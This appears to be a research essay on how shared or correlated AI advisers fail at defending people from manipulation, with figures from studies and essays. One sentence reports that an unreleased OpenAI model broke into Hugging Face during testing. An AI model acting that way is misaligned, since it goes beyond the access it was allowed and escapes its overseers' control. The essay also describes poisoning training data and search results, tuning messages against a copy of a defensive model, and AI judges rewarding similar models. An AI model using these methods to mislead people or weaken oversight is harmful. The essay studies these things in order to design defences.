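Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected failure. In its model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates, and each can use either its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. Two independent rankings together contain more information than one shared ranking, so under some conditions the firms hire worse candidates overall when both use the shared one, even though each firm does better by using it whatever the other does.

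The same thing could happen with advisers. Suppose the best one misses 10 percent of manipulative messages and its rivals miss 12 percent. Anyone comparing them would pick the best. But if three friends each used a different rival, the rivals failed independently, and the friends followed the majority verdict, they would fall for only 4 percent of the messages. If they all switched to the best adviser, their failure rate would rise to 10 percent.

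*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) raised a related concern, outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with real résumés and 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random.

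In the forum, a shared filter could shut out the hen farmer who changed his mind. If each member's filter had an independent 60 percent chance of blocking his post, about 400 of the 1,001 members would still see it. If they all used the same filter, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of them would see it.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that these worries are often overstated. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, so a shared hiring algorithm changes who gets hired but not how many people get hired. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

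Those arguments are much less reassuring about defensive AI. No fixed number of farmers' posts has to get through, so every filter can block the same one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this difference with the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, though they expect competition to limit the effect. Hiring models also don't include an attacker who searches for the shared algorithm's mistakes and exploits them against everyone.

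Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it leads people to explore too little. They prove this for a simple model in which people repeatedly choose between two options, always taking whichever has done better so far. People who share all their records may abandon the better option after an unlucky start, and separate groups are more likely to find it eventually, as in Zollman's simulations of scientists. A shared recommendation system could similarly bury a good moral idea because the first few readers disliked it. But Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness, or a few people who ignore the recommendations, can prevent much of this.

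### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Different brands of AI often make the same mistakes, so using several of them to avoid monoculture protects a population less than it would if the brands failed independently.

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection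 between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, AI advisers could become better individually but worse at catching one another's errors.

Models' errors still overlap a lot in more recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

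One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent advisers a group is worth. If N advisers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would never bring the total above 1.7. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different calculation for 17 models that answer questions about images and found that they were worth fewer than three independent voters.

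But the overlap varies a lot with the models and the task, and it can vary even between the same two brands. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of eight other models averaged 0.90.

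### Why different brands may share a flaw

Companies train their models on many of the same public texts. They may also build on the same base models, train one model on another's outputs, and use the same tests to judge improvements. For these reasons, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendor names as weak evidence that models are independent. In software experiments it reviews, combining models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models were independent. Spiro adds that training on people's ratings may push different models toward similar ideas of a helpful answer.

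For moral questions, those ratings could matter more than which company made the model. Suppose five companies reward their models for sounding balanced and considerate, and raters find it considerate to reassure people who feel guilty about eating meat. All five advisers might then give too little weight to the woman's doubts, even though no company or government deliberately made them do so.

Shared flaws also help attackers who can't get a copy of the adviser they want to fool, because inputs designed to fool one machine-learning system often fool others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a weakness in a superhuman program for the board game Go that also turned up in other Go programs. That result may not carry over to advisers, but it shows that very strong systems can share a weakness.

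For example, suppose a message that gets past one brand of defensive AI has a 50 percent chance of getting past any other. If the trade body sends an untested message to people spread across many brands, about 10 percent will fall for it. If it first finds a message that gets past a model it can run on its own computers, about 50 percent will.

### Shaping what many models read

An attacker can also target the sources that many advisers rely on, either by putting material where AI companies will collect it for training or by publishing pages that an AI will find when it searches the web. Either method could influence several brands of adviser without any contact with the companies or their users.

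*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about training data. In a widely used collection of training texts, the researchers found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but up to 24 percent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When the researchers further trained an older open model on as few as 6,400 state media documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers.

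They also found that, across 37 countries, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is strong evidence that a government that controls its own press can influence foreign AI systems without trying to.

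The evidence on deliberate attempts to influence AI models is more mixed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at AI models than at human readers. TildeOpen's own training data excludes the network. The paper cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of answers. But a later academic study of four chatbots found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2025).

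*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest recent study, suggests that ordinary search habits matter more than the Pravda network. It covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, collected during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. Two Latvians using the same assistant could therefore see quite different sources if they asked in different languages.

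The danger is greater on subjects that few people have written about. GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), using contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. The two models repeated the claims about equally often, in 70 and 71 percent of their answers, but Claude warned readers more often. It flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

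GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. This removed almost all of them from the results but didn't measurably change how often the answers agreed with the claims. The test covered only 34 answers, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, blocking the original sites may not help once a claim has spread to others.

The trade body could use the same approach on a topic that only it has written about, such as a new barn design. If it published 50 favorable pages under different names, five brands of adviser might all find those pages and little else. The woman could ask all five and get answers that agreed, but she would have learned little beyond what the trade body wanted to tell her.

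### When nobody is left to notice

People often discover their mistakes because someone else got a different answer. If all 1,001 people use the same AI and it misses a message, they will all get the same wrong answer. The woman may even become more confident because her friends checked the message too, although their checks weren't independent.

A few people with independent advisers could make it much more likely that someone notices manipulation the shared AI missed. If ten of the 1,001 people had AIs that each independently missed 10 percent of manipulative messages, the chance that all ten would miss a given message would be one in ten billion. But their warnings would still have to reach everyone else, and the shared AI may be filtering or annotating those warnings. If it missed the manipulation, there is no obvious reason it would treat the warnings as credible.

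The shared AI might even favor the advisers that made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The minority would therefore need a way to reach people directly, such as a public notice that the shared AI can't hide or reword.

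People who don't use AI could also notice its mistakes, but they may have the same biases. Spiro found that the three models' errors varied by subject in much the same way as human forecasters' errors had before ChatGPT existed, though the comparison covered only five categories. The models had probably learned the biases from human writing. Even so, the human crowd's combined forecasts were more accurate than any model's, so people with some of the same biases can still provide a useful check.

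It is less clear whether people are already picking up AI's errors. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved toward the models' mistakes. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Its participants were also experienced forecasters, and ordinary users may be more willing to copy an answer.

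Shared mistakes could also become harder to correct. If the advisers persuaded people that hens hardly suffer, those people would write posts and articles reflecting that belief. Developers might then train the next advisers on this writing, and an auditor comparing the new advisers with public opinion would find that the two agreed. Mistakes about values would be the hardest to correct, since no measurement would expose them.

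### What diversity costs

Diversity among advisers isn't always worthwhile, because the alternatives may be less accurate. If the best adviser misses 10 percent of manipulative messages and the alternatives miss 20 percent, moving half the population to the alternatives raises the average number of people misled from 100 to 150 in every 1,000. An attacker could mislead even more by targeting people with the weaker advisers. When someone reports a flaw in a shared adviser, its maker can also protect everyone at once, while many small developers might fix it slowly or never hear of it.

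People who consult several advisers have to decide what to do when the advisers disagree. Suppose two independent advisers each miss 10 percent of manipulative messages and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones.

| When the user heeds a warning | Manipulative messages missed | Harmless messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| She has only one adviser | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two advisers warns her | 1% | 9.75% |
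| Both advisers warn her | 19% | 0.25% |

Acting on a warning from either of two AI advisers makes sense for fraud. But it nearly doubles the false alarms, and when the messages are arguments about values, that could keep a user from hearing some of the ideas she most needs to hear. If the two advisers always made the same mistakes, consulting both would be no better than consulting one. When they disagree, she could also be tempted to believe whichever one she likes better.

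Hedden and Raghavan suggest "ensembling", which combines many algorithms into one that everyone uses. In their hiring simulations, a shared ensemble chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, because every decision used all of the available information. But an ensemble of defenders also gives attackers a single target. If three independent advisers each missed 10 percent of manipulative messages, a majority vote of the three would miss only 2.8 percent. An attacker who could test 20 messages on a copy would have an 88 percent chance of finding one that fooled a single adviser, but a 43 percent chance of finding one that fooled the ensemble. Testing about 74 messages would raise the chance against the ensemble to 88 percent.

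### Choosing and measuring useful differences

The most useful advisers to add are those that succeed where the existing ones fail. A different company's chatbot may add little if it reads the same websites. For a claim about barns, a better second check might be an AI that uses only farm inspection records, or a vet who visits the barns herself. For an argument, it might be a tool that checks each step without predicting whether the conclusion is popular. For a moral premise, it could be people from different traditions, who might object to assumptions that all the AIs accept.

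Most people could still use the best adviser while a small group relied on separately developed checkers that attackers can't download or query. The group could publish warnings about messages the main adviser had let through. Unlike splitting the population into isolated communities, this would let everyone keep talking to each other. The group would need protection from attackers, who would gain a lot by corrupting it, and its warnings would need independent review, since its members could be wrong.

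To find out whether the checkers really differ, auditors could give them all the same messages and count how many get past every one. Counting the overlap between pairs isn't enough. Suppose three checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 messages, and each pair has 20 misses in common. Then 20 messages get past all three if every pair shares the same 20 misses, but none do if each pair shares a completely different 20.

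In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed on the same problems predicted only about 2 percent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that pairwise measurements can make a group of AI advisers look safer than it is.

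An audit would need many messages to rule out rare shared failures. If none of 300 messages got past every adviser, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who could test messages on all the advisers would need about 69 tries for an even chance of finding one that fools them all. Auditors should also create messages that fool one adviser and measure how many others they fool, because ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to how advisers handle messages designed to exploit a flaw.

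Questions about values have no answer key, so auditors could compare how similar the advisers' answers are, but some similarity is expected when they answer the same question. A simple similarity score can also mislead. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda, et al., 2026) found that between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above a threshold that earlier research had used as a sign of convergence.

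They did find concentration in some cases. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. But less common comparisons also appeared, and prompting made the answers more varied. An auditor could test AI advisers in a similar way, by asking each one for every serious consideration about eating hens and comparing the lists with those of people who have thought about the question without AI. If all the advisers left out a consideration that many of those people listed, such as the chicks that hatcheries kill, the auditor would have found a shared gap without having to decide how much that consideration should matter.

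## Who would supply and pay for defense outside the laboratory?

Audits, separate checkers and the adviser all cost money. In the experiments, researchers built the defense, paid for it and switched it on. Outside the laboratory, someone has to want a defense enough to pay for it, and the people who need one most may not know they need it.

In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein compare defense against manipulation with software security. When Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, it started Project Glasswing to strengthen important systems before attackers had similar models. The project has $100 million in funding and the backing of dozens of American organizations. Ginis and Klein point out that software has owners who will pay to protect it, while human attention doesn't. Victims of manipulation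 are also often the last to realize what happened. Unlike people who lose money, people whose beliefs have shifted may not notice the change, and if they do, they usually find a justification for the new belief.

A worthwhile defense can look like a waste of money to someone who doesn't notice most of her losses from manipulation. Suppose manipulation costs a person $1,000 a year in bad decisions, and a $240 annual subscription would prevent half of that. The subscription would save her $500 a year. But if she notices only a fifth of her losses, she will think it saves her $100 and cancel it.

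The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because companies do protect people's attention when they have a reason to. Email providers filter spam for free because it annoys their customers and fills their servers. The trade body's system gives nobody a similar reason to act, since the woman enjoys its company and would never complain about it.

Ginis and Klein propose a shared registry of manipulation techniques, like the databases of known software flaws. They also propose testing models for flattery and persuasive power before companies deploy them widely. A registry would cost much less than Glasswing, but every defender could use it without contributing, so it would probably need a public or charitable funder.

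### Getting people's attention

Attackers have practical problems too. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. An attacker first has to get someone's attention, and Simon thinks changing a view the person already holds is even harder. The experiments skipped the problem of getting attention by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

Suppose the trade body contacts a million strangers and 2 percent of them have a real conversation with its AI. If those 20,000 people respond like participants in the 2026 policy experiments, the average shift across the million will be about 0.26 points on a 100-point scale right after the conversations and 0.04 points some months later. Simon expects these bottlenecks to also limit good uses of persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking. They would also limit a defender who has to get people to read a warning.

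This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon transform public opinion by approaching strangers. It is less reassuring about fraud, where one success can pay for many failures. Ginis and Klein mention the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The difficulty of getting people's attention also does little to protect the woman, since she went to the forum to talk about meat, and it doesn't hinder a company whose product people already use every day.

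### Personal agents as suppliers

Such companies are also the most likely suppliers of defense. OpenAI and Meta now sell personal agents, AI assistants that can browse the web, send email and buy things for their users. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), these agents can get access to emails, logins and calendars. An adviser that had to detect a slow persuasion campaign would need much of the same access.

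Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set it up within about six weeks, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse is free except for heavier use or more advanced models, and Meta plans to charge businesses when it helps them make a sale. Most of Meta's revenue still comes from advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter.

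OpenAI first offered its agents, called Dots, only to people paying $100 a month. On December 2 the company extended them to its $20 plan and to Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). The number of Dots users does not seem to be public, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers, and advertising.

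ChatGPT's advertising started in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers were using it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put annualized revenue from the ads at $3 billion in early December, though the rate had been $2 billion before a holiday shopping spike.

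### Can one company sell both influence and protection?

A company that sells access to its users has good reason to keep out fraudsters and spammers, who drive users away and pay it nothing. It has much less reason to protect users from the businesses that pay for that access. For example, if an egg producer paid an AI agent's maker a 5 percent fee on sales, the maker would lose $10 when the agent talked a user out of a $200 order. Users might therefore get real protection from strangers but very little from businesses that pay the maker.

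Keeping the two activities apart helps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how one system writes ChatGPT's replies while another reads the conversation and picks the ads. If the separation holds, an advertiser can't buy a change in the answer. But the woman might still ask whether hens suffer, get an honest reply, and see an ad for "happy" eggs beneath it. Separation is also harder when the recommendation itself is the product, as when Muse picks a shop.

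Meta's longer-term plan is to have personal agents deal directly with businesses' agents, and it is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would allow this. Osmonbekov notes that this could give Meta more influence over which sellers people find. A seller's AI would also try to persuade the woman's agent instead of the woman, in an exchange she may never read.

A company funded only by subscriptions would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it would still gain from flattering people into staying. Other organizations might pay for defense, but mostly for the parts that serve them. A bank would pay to stop its customers sending money to criminals, and an employer would pay to stop staff giving away passwords, but neither would lose anything if those people were misled about an unrelated subject such as hens.

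Computing costs are probably a smaller obstacle than incentives. A warden weaker than the attacker did almost as well as an equally strong one, so a basic adviser could be fairly cheap, at least for decisions about money and file access.

### Deposits and liability

Christiano's institutional defenses would instead change the attacker's incentives. He imagined that people who wanted him to read their messages would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, as he would judge it on reflection. Even if his AI recognized attacks only afterward, or only occasionally, an attacker would still have something to lose. He compared this to physical safety, which people mostly get from whoever governs the space they are in.

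To see how rare detection can still deter, suppose the woman's forum requires a deposit for each account and returns it when the account closes in good standing. Assume the following:

- Each manipulative message earns the trade body $5 on average, for instance through a 10 percent chance of keeping a customer worth $50.
- Reviewers catch 1 percent of manipulative messages, and each message has the same independent chance.
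- When they catch one, the account closes and loses its deposit.
- Sending messages costs nothing.

An account will then send 100 messages on average before reviewers catch it, and earn $500. Any deposit above $500 makes the campaign lose money, even though 99 percent of the messages go undetected. The trade body can't avoid this loss by stopping early. With a $500 deposit, an account that planned to stop after 50 messages would earn about $197 on average, but it would have a 39.5 percent chance of losing the deposit first, which is an average loss of about $197.

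The trouble is what this does to honest members. Suppose reviewers also wrongly condemn one honest message in 1,000.

| Share of manipulative messages caught | Deposit needed to deter | Honest member's average loss over 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $5 |
| 1% | $500 | $48 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $476 |

In the last row, reviewers condemn honest and manipulative messages equally often. The farmer who has changed his mind earns nothing by posting, so he would leave long before the trade body did. Deposits therefore work only if reviewers can recognize manipulation at least some of the time, even if late. This is realistic for an invented cousin or a misleading audit, but much less so for a bad moral argument, which nobody may ever be able to show was bad.

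Legal liability is better for the farmer because it doesn't require money in advance. But it works only if the forum can identify the sender and the sender has something to lose. A trade body could act through a shell company with no assets. Making an intermediary liable avoids that problem. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of certain payment scams, up to £85,000, with the victim's bank and the recipient's bank sharing the cost. This gives the banks a reason to pay for fraud detection that their customers might not have bought. A forum liable for manipulation would have a similar reason to buy a filter, but also a reason to block anything that looked risky, including the farmer's post.

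### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique substantially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

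The trade body's campaign might well escape this ban, even though inventing a cousin is certainly deceptive. The woman ate meat before the campaign and still does, so a regulator would have to prove that she would otherwise have stopped, and that eating meat did significant harm to a person, not just to hens. The ban would apply far more clearly to an AI that talked a pensioner out of her savings. The Act's disclosure rule for chatbots would probably be easier to enforce against the trade body, since its system poses as a human, though disclosure alone might not weaken the system's influence.

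### What the AI companies have promised

The largest AI companies also have safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI's does not.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google DeepMind must document its case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company describes the threshold as exploratory and may change it substantially. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework as a whole for relying on the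 company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

The framework recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. Such defenses may be viable in an election, where journalists and rival parties look for trickery. But if Ginis and Klein are right, nobody has much incentive to build them for private deliberation.

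In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible severe risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

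In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepted that much of the response has to come from society but didn't think this excused the company. OpenAI's last criterion is that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change in someone's values is clearly not instantaneous, but it could be irremediable if she no longer wants to reverse it. It is also hard to measure, which counts against including it in the framework however serious it is.

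OpenAI is now revising the framework for other reasons. In 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The announcement doesn't mention persuasion, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework as the current one. The episode fits Ginis and Klein's comparison well, because the break-in had a victim that could notice it and OpenAI responded with expensive precautions within weeks.

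None of these promises binds a trade body that runs an open model on its own computers.

### Unequal protection

If people have to buy their own defenses, some will have much better ones than others. OpenAI's plans range from a free version with advertising to one that costs $500 a month, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, September 2026). Protection also depends on whether a person suspects she needs an adviser, sets one up, and listens to its advice.

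When a group decides together, unequal protection also harms its protected members. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule to improve conditions for hens, and 520 would support it after careful thought. The trade body can change the minds of one in ten undefended supporters. If half of the supporters have perfect defenses, the trade body wins over 26 of the other 260, and the rule fails with 494 votes even though the protected supporters all vote for it. For the rule to pass, more than about 62 percent of supporters would need protection.

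In practice the trade body could do even better by spending only on people without good advisers. Each person's defense is therefore worth more to the group than to that person, which is a reason to subsidize defense or include a basic version in every free plan. Giving everyone the same free adviser would bring back the danger that everyone's defense fails at once, so a voucher that people could spend on any of several advisers might be better.

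People without a trusted adviser may also find cheaper ways to protect themselves. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how fear of manipulation could lead people to limit themselves and their children to material that fits their ideology, and in an extreme case could split society into completely isolated groups. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worried less about AI swinging elections than about a steady loss of trust in institutions. Trusting nobody is free and would keep the trade body from persuading people, but it would also keep the farmer from persuading them.
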